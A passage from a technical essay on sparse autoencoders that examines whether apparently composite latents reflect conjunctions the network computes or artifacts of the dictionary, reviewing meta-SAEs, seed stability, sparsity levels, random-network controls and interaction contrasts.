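The remainder is 11% at γ = 0.5 and 33% at γ = 1. At γ = 1, the interaction component is as long as the vector for "blue", yet the parts still explain two thirds of the direction. If the meta-SAE's average remainder of 45% were all interaction, γ would be about 1.27. A reader such as R3 takes its input only from c, so its response does not depend on how much longer a + b is than c.

The size of the remainder also depends on the other latents in the dictionary. If the SAE also activates "blue" and "square" latents on blue squares, the third latent only has to supply γc, and the regression finds no blue or square component in it. The same network with γ = 0.5 can therefore give a remainder of 11% or 100%. Even a remainder of zero does not rule out a neuron like R2, which reads a + b and computes the conjunction itself.

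A large remainder is also hard to interpret. Some of it may be noise from training the first SAE, and some may be parts that the meta-SAE missed because it uses only about four meta-latents for each direction. Allowing more terms, or adding candidates from other SAEs, would shrink the remainder if it consists of missed parts. Retraining the first SAE from a different random initialization would show which portion recurs and which is noise.

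A stable remainder need not be a conjunction. Science, fame and Germany describe Max Planck as well as Einstein, so a network that distinguishes the two must represent the difference somehow. It may add a vector for Einstein because it recognises the name, rather than because it has combined "German" with "physicist". Bart and colleagues accept that "Einstein is greater than the sum of his meta-latents", and leave open whether the remainder is unique to him or would decompose further.

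### Which dictionary is made of which

Leask and colleagues explain the latents of a large SAE as combinations of simpler ones like those in small SAEs. Peng and colleagues apply the same kind of regression in the opposite direction, explaining the latents of small SAEs, the "molecules", as combinations of latents from a large one. They treat the large SAE's latents as stand-ins for the true features. They worked with embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, one latent responds to the word "transform" and to the Transformers films. The regression splits it into latents for the word, the film franchise, electrical transformers and related ideas, all from an SAE with 131,072 latents. In an SAE with 2,048 latents, a latent for the prefix "ab" is 0.85 times the large SAE's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its direction for the broader prefix "a".

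The regression alone isn't enough to tell which side is right, because parts can also look like mixtures of composites. In the additive code, the best non-negative fit to "blue" from "blue square" and "blue circle" gives each a weight of 0.47 and explains 67% of "blue". That is more than the meta-SAE explains on average, even though "blue" is simple by construction. Similarly, in the comparison by Peng and colleagues, the large SAE's latents come out as pure single features only because that SAE supplies the features.

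Their examples also show that a latent's direction may reveal little about when it is active. The 2,048-latent SAE has a latent whose direction is almost purely "a" (0.92 of "a" and 0.10 of "ah"). It is active on all examples with the prefix "ah", but on only 24% of those with "ab", where the more specific latent takes over. A latent counts as composite because of when it is active, but the regression uses only its direction.

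### How much fit to expect by chance

Four terms chosen from 2,304 candidates will explain something even if the candidates are random. In 768 dimensions, a random direction accounts for 1/768 of d's squared length on average, or 0.13%. The best of 2,304 random directions accounts for roughly

2 ln(2304)/768 ≈ 2%

so the best four explain at most about 8%. The meta-SAE's 55% is far above this, and random isotropic directions can't be the explanation.

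But random candidates are too weak a control for a trained meta-SAE. Decoder directions are unlikely to fill the space evenly. If they and the random candidates effectively occupied only 100 dimensions, the best four candidates could explain almost half of a direction. Leask and colleagues also measured the fit on the same directions they used to train the meta-SAE. With about 21 decoder directions for each meta-latent, the meta-SAE could fit them well by placing a meta-latent at the centre of each group of similar directions, without finding the parts that make up any of them.

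One remedy is to hold back a tenth of the decoder directions, train the meta-SAE on the rest, and measure its fit on the held-out tenth. A control for the uneven shape of the space is to express the directions along their main axes of variation, shuffle the values on each axis between latents, and train an identical meta-SAE on the result. The shuffle preserves how much the directions vary along each axis but breaks up the combinations of values. Only the fit in excess of this control would be evidence of shared parts. A single latent's decomposition needs a similar comparison, ideally with the fits of many latents not suspected of being composites.

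Results on ordinary SAEs suggest that these precautions are worthwhile. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of the four SAE types they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. They also trained SAEs on language models while keeping the decoder directions at or near random values, or freezing the encoder. These baselines scored up to 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. High explained variance and sensible labels are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has the right directions, and there is little reason to think they are stronger evidence for a meta-SAE.

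Some tests do distinguish trained SAEs from SAEs with random decoder directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the random ones are markedly worse at controlling a known circuit, the one a model uses to work out which of two people received something. Unlike the regression on decoder directions, that test measures an effect on the model's output.

### Similar meanings without shared parts

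Even a fit that beats every control may reflect similarity rather than composition. Suppose a network gives each famous scientist a separate vector and places these vectors near each other because later layers treat scientists alike. If every pair has a cosine of 0.47, as Einstein and Edison do, then the average direction of a large group explains about 47% of each vector. A meta-SAE would learn this average, and a language model would label it "scientists", but neither result would show whether the network writes and reads that direction as a separate property.

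The SAE's objective also affects which decoder directions end up close together. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimum of an idealised SAE loss must meet. These conditions relate the angles between decoder directions to how the other latents behave while a given latent is off. They imply that no latent in an optimal dictionary is active only when another one is, so the dictionary can't contain both "base64" (a way of writing data as text) and "digits in base64". It has to split the general concept into specific latents, each carrying some of the shared direction. Real SAEs satisfied the conditions on their training data but increasingly failed them on data less like it.

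For families like this one, the SAE's training objective is enough to explain why the latents decompose, which favours the view that the SAE did the merging. Peng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about clusters of similar latents, such as those for places in San Francisco, and predict that the similarity will fade once an SAE has enough latents and can use enough of them at once. For the latents that best matched prefixes beginning with "a", the median cosine between pairs fell from 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in one with 131,072. The larger SAE could also use twice as many latents per text, so the effect of having more latents is hard to separate from the effect of using more at once. A similar drop would also occur if the larger SAE had simply given the average direction its own latent.

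### Penalising latents that split

Later work compares SAEs by how much of the variance in their decoder directions a meta-SAE can explain. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained meta-SAEs on standard SAEs and on Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to keep general concepts intact. Each meta-SAE had a quarter as many meta-latents as the SAE had latents, with about four active at a time. At the largest size, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance for the standard SAE and 42% for the Matryoshka SAE. The paper interprets the lower figure as a sign that the Matryoshka SAE's latents are better separated. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* similarly treats the variance that meta-SAEs explain as evidence of many redundant and composite latents.

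A low score doesn't by itself make an SAE better, though. An SAE with random, evenly spread decoder directions should score lower than either of these, because its directions share no structure that a meta-SAE could use.

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, goes further and trains the SAE and its meta-SAE together. The SAE pays a penalty for each decoder direction that the meta-SAE reconstructs well:

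pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖²/σ²)

Here d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of direction dᵢ, and σ² sets how close d̂ᵢ must be to dᵢ for the penalty to be large. On GPT-2 Large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between latents' activity by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248, but it also raised the squared reconstruction error by 9.3%. Using the reconstructions in place of the real activations raised GPT-2's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary SAE.

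The gains are real but small, with the new latent scoring higher than its closest counterpart in only 51.6% of pairs. Most of the examples also concern a problem other than composite latents. In one, a latent for "too" splits into one for "too" meaning "excessively" and one for "too" meaning "also". The original latent was active on either meaning, whereas a composite is active only when all its parts are present. The original also had a higher interpretability score (0.727) than the two latents that replaced it (0.681 and 0.174).

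Levinson says that some composites, such as Einstein, may be a good use of a latent. The strongest penalty made the results worse, raising the correlations by about 3% and the reconstruction error by 13–20%. Levinson attributes this to the penalty forcing directions apart even where their similarity reflects real structure in the data.

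## Checking whether the latent survives a change of dictionary

The coefficients a regression assigns to a composite depend on what else the SAE has learned. Researchers can test this dependence directly by training another SAE on the same layer and looking for the composite there. They can change the new SAE's width (the number of latents), sparsity level, random seed for the starting weights, training text or architecture. The network stays fixed, so any difference comes from the SAE or its training data.

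Suppose the original SAE has a "blue square" latent. The new SAE may also have a latent that is active only on blue squares. Or blue squares may activate two latents, a "blue" one that also responds to blue circles and a "square" one that also responds to red squares, in which case the composite has split into its parts. Or the new SAE may have nothing that matches either description. SAE researchers also use "splitting" for a general latent that gives way to narrower ones, as when "blue square" becomes "large blue square" and "small blue square", which increases the number of composites.

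### Matching latents across dictionaries

Most studies match latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a latent stable if the SAE from each of the other seeds has a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the latent's own, and unstable if none of them does.

As in stitching, an additive "blue square" latent only just reaches this threshold with each of its parts, so it counts as stable even if the other SAEs contain only the parts. Adding an interaction component with γ = 0.5 lowers the cosine with each part to 1/√2.25 ≈ 0.67, which makes the latent unstable when compared with the same SAEs. The rule would then favor the dictionary artifact over the latent with the interaction component.

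Comparing when the latents are active avoids this. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define the co-activation of two latents with activities f and g as

ρ = E[fg] / √(E[f²]·E[g²])

where E is the average over inputs. They prove that decoder cosine and co-activation can disagree completely: two latents can have a cosine of 1 and a co-activation of 0, or the reverse, even if both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. If one blue thing in ten is a square, "blue square" and "blue" have a co-activation of √0.1 ≈ 0.32, which clearly separates them. If nine in ten are squares, it is 0.95, and one has to look specifically at blue things that aren't squares.

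A third option is to remove each latent's contribution and compare the resulting changes in the network's output. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if the later layers are linear, the similarity between these changes equals ρ times the cosine between the two latents' effects on the output, so it can't exceed ρ. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass an output test alongside how many have a high decoder cosine. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed the output test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

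The result also depends on how latents are matched. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) pairs latents one to one, and counts a pair as shared only if the encoder and decoder pairings agree and both cosines exceed 0.7. This guards well against loose matches, but a composite that has split needs two partners, and one-to-one pairing allows only one. Suvorikova and colleagues instead divide each latent's weight (its average squared activity) among several counterparts. For a single composite, the simplest check is probably to give the new SAE inputs with both parts, each part alone, and neither, and list the active latents.

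### When the latent disappears

Most latents may not reappear even when only the seed changes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B and found that different seeds shared only 30% of them. A composite's disappearance under a new seed is therefore notable only if other latents of similar frequency and strength usually survive.

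The information a latent carried can also remain when the latent is missing from the new dictionary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent is to reappear in a newly trained SAE. Stable latents carried most of the signal for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones had weak individual effects and responded mostly to rare surface forms of text. But in a synthetic model whose true features occupied several dimensions, SAEs could recover the right subspace while dividing it into different latents each time. A conjunction might likewise be spread over several latents in the new dictionary, none of which looks like "blue square".

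An SAE can also leave out a conjunction that the network really has. Suppose its "blue" and "square" latents already reconstruct a + b, and a further latent could supply γc. With activity s, that latent would bring the remaining loss to

(γ − s)² + λs

which is smallest at s = γ − λ/2. If γ is below λ/2, the SAE does best to keep the latent inactive, however wide its dictionary is. In a TopK SAE, a weak interaction component competes with everything else in the activation for one of the k places. Yet a later neuron with large weights could still read c.

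A narrower dictionary is an especially weak test. It may not have room for all the combinations, as in the example with three colours and three shapes, but lack of room can just as easily remove a genuine feature, as it did with the "make sure" latent. If a latent disappears, it depends on the choice of dictionary, but the network may still compute the conjunction.

### When the latent persists

A composite that returns under every seed may still be an artifact, because SAEs trained with the same objective share the same bias. For the coloured shapes, the dictionary of combinations has the lower loss for any λ above zero, so ten seeds might all produce "blue square" only because the loss function favours it. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This stability does not necessarily mean that their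 latents are closer to what the network uses.

Changing the type of sparsity is more informative. A TopK SAE with k = 1 can reconstruct the coloured shapes only with composites, but with k = 2, separate latents for colour and shape give the same loss. In a language model, however, merging two features can free an active latent for a third, so the pressure to merge remains while k is too small to cover every feature in the activation.

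A composite latent can also persist because its parts occur together in the training text, as "Einstein" and its capital E do. Training on new text helps test for this only if the new text contains the parts separately or in different proportions. A corpus with many blue circles would test "blue square" better than a larger sample of the original corpus.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* retrains an SAE seven times on Gemma 2 2B, each time keeping the latents that contribute most to next-token prediction. A core of 197 latents survived the last two selections and could be reused at other sparsity levels. But each new SAE received the encoder directions of the previous core as fixed weights, so some of this persistence is built into the method. The result shows that these directions remain useful when the decoder and the rest of the dictionary are relearned,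 but not that an SAE trained from scratch would find them again.

### Sparsity set too low

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what happens when an SAE can activate fewer latents than there are features present. They measured sparsity by L0, the average number of active latents per input. They mostly used BatchTopK SAEs, which fix this average over a batch but let the number of active latents vary between inputs.

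Their smallest toy model has five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. One feature tends to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. Another SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct solution, but training mixed some of that one feature's direction into the latents for all four others. When the feature was negatively correlated with the others, training mixed in a negative amount of its direction instead.

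In a larger model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, every latent was affected when the SAE's L0 was 5, but many remained correct when it was 18. The faulty SAE had a mean squared reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that had the true features but could use only five latents per input. Choosing the SAE with the best reconstruction at a given sparsity would therefore select the wrong dictionary.

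These mixtures aren't strictly composite latents, because a latent for one feature that has absorbed part of a correlated feature's direction can activate without both features being present. The finding matters more for the decoder regression, where a correlated feature can look like part of the latent. This mixing might explain why the Android latent contained a direction for Californian cities.

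Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the decoder to detect when L0 is too low. For a batch of B activations, they subtract the decoder's constant vector, take the inner product with every decoder direction, and sort the results from largest to smallest. The score is the value at position nB, where n is well above any plausible L0. Most latents at that rank should be unrelated to the input, so the score should be close to zero unless their directions mix many features, which would raise it. In the toy model, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The average absolute cosine between decoder directions worked about as well.

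They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The score rose sharply below an L0 of roughly 200, and small sets of latents best predicted human-labelled concepts at about the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The score is less reliable at high L0, where it sometimes stays almost flat. A single L0 may also be too low for some latents and too high for others.

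A composite found at an L0 of 50 should therefore be checked at an L0 of 200 or more, preferably with an SAE trained from scratch. In the toy model, an SAE that started at an L0 of 2 never fully recovered after its L0 was raised to 11, while one that started at 20 and was lowered to 11 learned the correct features.

### Architectures meant to prevent merging

A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each activation several times, using only the first m latents each time:

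loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

The training loss also includes a small term that revives unused latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* used five values of m for Gemma 2 2B, from 2,048 to 65,536. With three colours and three shapes, a first group of six latents can reconstruct everything if each learns one colour or shape. The "blue" and "square" latents remain active in the full SAE, so a later composite latent has nothing to add if the code is additive. If γ is above zero, a later latent can still supply γc. A "blue square" latent in a late group would therefore be better evidence of a computed conjunction than the same latent in an ordinary SAE, although it could also be correcting errors left by the early latents.

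The paper measures composition by averaging each latent's highest decoder cosine with any other latent. For two colours and two shapes, this average is 0.5 for the dictionary of combinations and 0 for the dictionary of parts. The average was substantially lower for Matryoshka SAEs than for the other architectures, in line with the meta-SAE comparison. At an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs explained 70% of the variance, slightly less than the 72% for BatchTopK SAEs.

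The clearest improvement was in absorption, where a general latent stops responding to cases that a more specific latent covers. The absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. The paper's toy model also tests absorption, using features that occur only when a more general feature is present, so it doesn't test independent properties such as colour and shape.

OrtSAE discourages merging more directly, by penalising decoder directions that are too similar. *C²R* (2026) criticises this penalty for treating all latents alike, which can destroy rare features. It proposes a penalty based on activity instead, and reports further improvements from using both penalties together. A lower average cosine between decoder directions is weak evidence that OrtSAE has found the network's own parts, because OrtSAE is trained to lower it. In the coloured-shapes example, OrtSAE's penalty favours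 parts over combinations, but it would do so whether later neurons read colour and shape separately (R1) or only together (R2).

### New combinations of known parts

If a dictionary really contains the parts, their latents should stay active when the parts are combined. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this by adding adjectives to nouns. They compared the latents active on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, but typically 20% to 60% of the original latents switched off, and more did so as further adjectives were added. In synthetic data with additive features, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept the latents of both parts active.

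Bolik and colleagues counted the latents that were lost but not the composites that appeared, so their counts don't show whether composites such as "yellow shovel" had taken over. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause of the loss, since Matryoshka SAEs showed the same trend. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been detectable earlier in the network. At the noun, most of these had an encoder input close to zero, so they had faded rather than been strongly suppressed. TopK SAEs can't fully pass this test even in principle, because a new latent has to displace an old one.

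This complicates the search for a composite's parts. The dictionary may still contain a "shovel" latent that doesn't fire on yellow shovels, and its failure to fire there doesn't show that the network treats yellow shovels as a separate thing. One has to test the parts on their own as well as together.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, withheld some combinations of factors from the SAEs' training data. In the simplest version of their synthetic task, factors 1 and 2 occur together in training, as do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 occur together only in the test data. Given the true dictionary, an iterative method that infers the active factors separately for each input handled the new combinations almost perfectly, but SAEs did not. Replacing the SAEs' encoders with the iterative method hardly helped, because many of their decoder directions were wrong.

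In the coloured-shapes example, if the training data contain no blue squares, three latents for "blue circle", "red square" and "red circle" can reconstruct all of the data. Reconstructing a blue square would then require adding "blue circle" and "red square" and subtracting "red circle", but latents can't have negative activity. Poor reconstruction of a new combination might therefore look like evidence of an interaction component even when the model represents colour and shape additively. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested their methods on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, but they used ordinary text classification and withheld no combinations.

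### SAEs trained on random transformers

Another control trains SAEs in the same way on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used either the weights from before training or new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In many settings, the resulting SAEs had reconstruction and automated interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs for the trained models.

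In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while most latents in the random models remained tied to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that the usual aggregate scores fail to show this difference, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

They compared whole SAEs, but the same random-network control could be used for a single composite, such as Bricken's latent for "the" in physics. A random attention head still mixes in earlier tokens, so the activation at "the" may contain traces of physics vocabulary that an SAE can combine with the word itself. If an SAE for the random network has a latent that is active on the same inputs, learned computation isn't needed to explain the composite. Decoder cosines can't identify such a match, because directions in the two networks have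 no common meaning. Even with a match, the trained network could still have learned to use the conjunction. A match also wouldn't prove that the random network's code is additive, since random MLPs can produce interaction components too.

If the composite is missing from the random network, it depends on training, but training may have produced only its parts. A random transformer is unlikely to represent "German" or "physicist" in any general way. A trained one may represent the two separately, and its SAE can then merge them into one latent.

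### Knockoffs and the meaning of "real"

Anyone who searches thousands of latents for a relationship with some property will find a few by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method for limiting the share of false discoveries. Each latent gets an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but no information of its own about the property. A regression then predicts the property from the latents and copies together. The score for latent j is

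Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

where βⱼ is the latent's coefficient and β̃ⱼ is its copy's. For a latent that adds nothing, a positive score is as likely as a negative one. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are false.

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using the sentiment of film reviews as the property. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, 129 latents passed. The guarantee is only approximate here, because the copies follow a normal distribution, whereas SAE latents are never negative and often exactly zero.

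In this study, a latent is "real" if it helps predict the sentiment label once the other latents are taken into account. Enkhbayar describes the remaining 75% as noise or spurious correlations, which is too strong, because a latent for verb tense could fail this test even if the network relied on it constantly.

For a composite, the result depends on the label and on the rest of the dictionary. If the label depends on blue and square separately, "blue square" should fail when latents for both parts are included, but may pass when they aren't. If the label is whether a picture contains a blue square, the composite can pass even in a network that never combines colour and shape. Using one of the network's own outputs as the label would be better, but the test would still measure association, not whether the output depends on the latent.

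## Looking for a part of the activation that the sum does not explain

The interaction contrast compares the network's own activations, so it doesn't depend on any SAE's width, sparsity or random seed. In the formula for h, four activations were enough to recover the interaction component γc exactly. Real activations also represent other properties of the text, so an experimenter has to average over many inputs of each kind and check the result on new ones.

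### Four groups of matched inputs

For "blue square", the inputs could be sets of four sentences such as "She drew a blue square", with "blue circle", "red square" and "red circle" in the other three. If h̄ is the mean activation of a group, the estimate is

ĉ = h̄(both) − h̄(A only) − h̄(B only) + h̄(neither)

Shared words cancel within each set, so matched sets are less noisy than four unrelated collections of text. But the contrast would be the same whether the network had a special vector only for red circles or only for blue squares, because the text with neither property describes a blue square. Repeating the measurement with other colours and shapes would show which combination is responsible.

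The token where the activation is read also matters. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compared true and false statements such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", reading the activation at the period that ends each statement. Because the period is always the same token, any difference there must have come from attention to earlier words. Without the period, the last token was "star" or "planet", and the token vectors alone separated true from false slightly better than chance before the first layer. Reading at a shared token also gives the two-by-two design a built-in check, because the contrast must be zero before the first layer if the sentences are equally long.

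Noise gives ĉ some length even in a purely additive code. Suppose a and b have length one, the rest of each activation varies with a mean squared length of 10, and each group has 100 unmatched inputs. The noise then adds 4 × 10/100 = 0.4 to the squared length of ĉ, which looks like an interaction component with γ = 0.63. Computing ĉ on two separate sets of inputs and taking the inner product of the results removes this bias. Because the noise in the two sets is independent, the inner product is on average γ², which is zero in an additive code.

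Choosing the best layer after seeing the results adds another bias. Vicidomini measured this bias by randomly swapping "true" and "false" within pairs and repeating the whole search over layers. The score was the probability that a true statement ranks above a false one, where chance is 0.5. The search scored 0.938 with the real labels and still averaged 0.588 with the randomized ones.

### Truth and negation as a worked example

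Vicidomini also crossed truth with negation in a full two-by-two design on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. For example, "The Sun is not a planet" is true and negated. Let t₁ be the mean activation of true affirmative statements minus that of false affirmative ones, and t₂ the same difference for negated statements. In an additive code, t₁ and t₂ would be identical, but their cosine was −0.415. The interaction contrast of truth and negation is t₂ − t₁, which is about 1.7 times as long as either vector if t₁ and t₂ are equally long.

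This greatly affected classification. An axis fitted to affirmative statements ranked the true statement above the false one in 98% of comparisons between held-out affirmative statements, but in only 8% of comparisons between negated ones.

The interaction contrast depends on which properties one takes as the parts, so a nonzero contrast doesn't establish that the network has a special feature for true negated statements. "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is not a star" both name the correct category, although only the first is true. If the parts are "names the correct category" and "negated", then truth is the interaction, and t₂ − t₁ only reflects whether the category is correct. The network may well first compute whether "Sun" and "star" belong together and then account for "not". The code isn't additive with these parts either, because the interaction contrast becomes −(t₁ + t₂), which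 isn't zero. The direction t₁ + t₂ ranked negated statements correctly in 95% of comparisons. The design can therefore show that two chosen parts don't simply add, but not that the network starts from those parts.

### Missing combinations and rescaled vectors

Some composites don't allow all four groups. The name "Einstein" normally begins with a capital E, so ordinary inputs don't contain "Einstein" without the E. The other three groups determine the vector for E, but for Einstein they give only the sum a + γc, and more data would not separate the two terms. An experimenter could write "einstein" in lower case, but this would usually change the tokens too, and the activation might differ for that reason alone. This limitation matters because SAEs are most likely to merge parts that nearly always occur together.

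Rescaling can create a contrast where the network has none. Transformers normalise activations before each attention layer and MLP, and researchers often normalise them again before training an SAE. Suppose the code is additive and someone rescales every non-zero activation to length one. Blue alone stays a and square alone stays b, but a blue square becomes (a + b)/√2. The contrast is then

(a + b)/√2 − a − b = −0.29(a + b)

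This vector has a length of 0.41, although the network added nothing for the combination. It is a weighted sum of a and b, so it lies in their span. Projecting out that span removes the false contrast completely but leaves a component with its own direction, such as γc.

If the activations have other content in common, projecting out a and b isn't enough. Suppose every input also contains a unit vector m perpendicular to both. The false contrast is then about 0.16m − 0.13(a + b). It is safer to project out the span of all three comparison means ("neither", "A only" and "B only"), or to use activations from before the normalisation.

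The projection can also remove real effects. In the truth and negation example, t₂ points partly backwards along t₁. Rescaling can't produce this reversal, because it never changes the sign of a part's contribution. Projecting out t₁ would still discard the reversal and leave a remainder about 0.9 times as long as t₁, so it makes sense to report the contrast both before and after the projection.

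### Decoders that multiply latents

The two-by-two design tests one pair at a time. PolySAE, which Koromilas and colleagues developed, searches for interactions among all latents at once by adding products to the decoder:

x̂ = b + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z)

Here b is a constant vector, z contains the latents' activities, z ⊗ z contains all products of two activities, and the last term uses products of three. A, B and Γ are matrices, and the learned numbers λ₂ and λ₃ set the weight of the new terms. For each pair of latents, B has a column that the decoder adds when both latents are active. This column plays the role of c.

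With 16,384 latents there are 134 million pairs, far too many to give each its own decoder column. For GPT-2 Small, the decoder instead compresses z to 64 numbers, squares and cubes each of them, and maps the results back to the activation. The interaction vectors for all pairs therefore lie in the same 64-dimensional space. The squares include each latent multiplied by itself, so some of the added terms can adjust for the strength of a single latent without representing any conjunction.

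Koromilas and colleagues compared the length of each pair's interaction vector with how often the two latents were active together in a million texts, and found a correlation of only 0.06. In an ordinary SAE, the covariance between latents had a correlation of 0.82 with the same kind of count. They conclude that the product terms capture composition rather than frequency. The 0.06 correlation does show that the decoder hasn't simply copied co-occurrence, but random weights would probably also give a correlation close to zero. The 0.82 correlation is unsurprising, since covariance is a measure of how much two latents occur together.

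GPT-4o-mini then scored 70,000 of the 292,361 pairs with a non-negligible interaction, and 8,550 of them (12%) scored above 0.9 out of 1. The model was given the tokens that most activate each latent and sentences in which both latents were active, and it rated how well the sentences matched the concept that the pair implies. The prompt contained no information about the interaction vector, so "coffee" and "star" could score highly on a sentence about Starbucks regardless of how the decoder uses their product. Pairs that occur together but have weak interaction terms would be a useful baseline.

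In another experiment, Koromilas and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small towards 27 composite concepts, using 12 prompts for each. When they used PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil", the model completed a sentence about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL". With an ordinary SAE's directions, the model completed it with "Trans Mountain". PolySAE's directions raised the target word's rank among possible next tokens in 230 of 324 cases and did better than the ordinary SAE's on 21 of the 27 concepts.

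But they added only dᵢ + dⱼ, the sum of the two latents' first-order directions, so the experiment doesn't test whether the interaction vector has any effect. The success of a plain sum fits the case of R2 better, where the activation holds the parts and a later neuron combines them. A direct test would add the interaction vector alone and compare its effect with that of an equally long interaction vector from an unrelated pair.

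### What a better fit would mean

PolySAE mainly improved classification. When a classifier could use only one latent, it did about 8% better on average than with an ordinary SAE. The squared reconstruction error fell in only three of 12 combinations of language model and SAE type, stayed the same in two and rose in seven. All three improvements were for Matryoshka SAEs. These discourage composite latents, which may leave more for the product terms to explain, but the differences are small.

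Even a clear improvement in fit wouldn't show that the network computes a conjunction, because the product terms may be correcting errors caused by the SAE's own encoder. Suppose the network is additive and represents blue and square with unit vectors a and b, whose cosine is 0.2. Each latent takes the inner product with its own direction and subtracts 0.2, so that it stays off when only the other part is present. Its activity is then 0.8 when its part appears alone and 1.0 when both parts are present. A decoder that multiplies by 1.25 reconstructs the single parts correctly but overshoots on blue squares by 0.25(a + b). Adding −0.25(a + b) times the product of the two activities removes this error.

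A different encoder could avoid the problem for two latents, but not for every pair when thousands of latents overlap in a few hundred dimensions. The correction in this example lies in the span of the parts, so we could identify it by projecting out dᵢ and dⱼ. An interaction vector that points outside that span is more interesting, but it may still reflect a by-product of the network's computation.

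### How much of an SAE's error is non-linear

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, looked for interactions in what an SAE fails to reconstruct. Claflin trained an SAE on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, and then a second model to predict the SAE's error from its latents. The second model has a linear part and a non-linear part built on products of different latents:

Σᵢ<ⱼ (vᵢfᵢ)(vⱼfⱼ) = ½[(Σᵢ vᵢfᵢ)² − Σᵢ (vᵢfᵢ)²]

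Each vᵢ is a learned list of 300 numbers, and multiplication is entry by entry. The subtraction on the right removes each latent's product with itself, which PolySAE keeps.

The second model reduced the error on new data by 23.4%. The linear part accounted for 95.5% of this reduction and the non-linear part for the other 4.5%, which is roughly 1% of the SAE's original error. The linear gain is not evidence of interactions, and Claflin suggests that a much larger SAE could learn at least some of what the linear part captured.

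Claflin also trained the SAE and both additional parts together, which cut the reconstruction error by 41.3% compared with an ordinary SAE. Claflin then measured how much the reconstructions distorted the language model's next-word probabilities. The linear part alone reduced this distortion by 50.9%, and the non-linear part alone reduced it by 8.6%. Together they reduced it by 51.9%, so the products added only one percentage point to the reduction from the linear part alone.

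A small component can still affect a later neuron. To look for such effects, Claflin trained another SAE, with 7,500 latents, on the internal vectors of the non-linear part. Latent 4022 responded most strongly to differences between formal, informal, emotional and neutral texts. Claflin set it to several fixed values and measured how the scores of four groups of words changed, such as casual emotional words ("totally", "literally") and formal neutral ones ("perhaps", "therefore"). The interaction between formality and emotion was statistically significant (F = 5.06, p = 0.027).

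If there were no real effect, a result at least this strong would occur in about one test in 37. Claflin reports p-values from 0.026 to 0.040 at three settings, but these all concern the same latent, so they aren't independent confirmations. Claflin selected the latent for its response to the texts rather than for its effect on the output, so selection alone doesn't explain the result. Neither a comparison latent nor the linear part showed a significant interaction. The result still comes from a single latent out of 7,500, with a modest p-value, and needs to be repeated with other latents, texts and word lists.

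Even a solid replication would leave a problem with the design, because the test looks at formality and emotion in the words whose scores changed, not in the input. The interaction came mainly from the casual emotional words, whose scores moved in the opposite direction. A fixed vector that shifts those words differently from the rest would produce the same result in a network with a purely additive code. The test suggests that latent 4022 has a specific effect on the output, but it does not show that the activation contains an extra component when formality and emotion occur together.

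### XORs of unrelated properties

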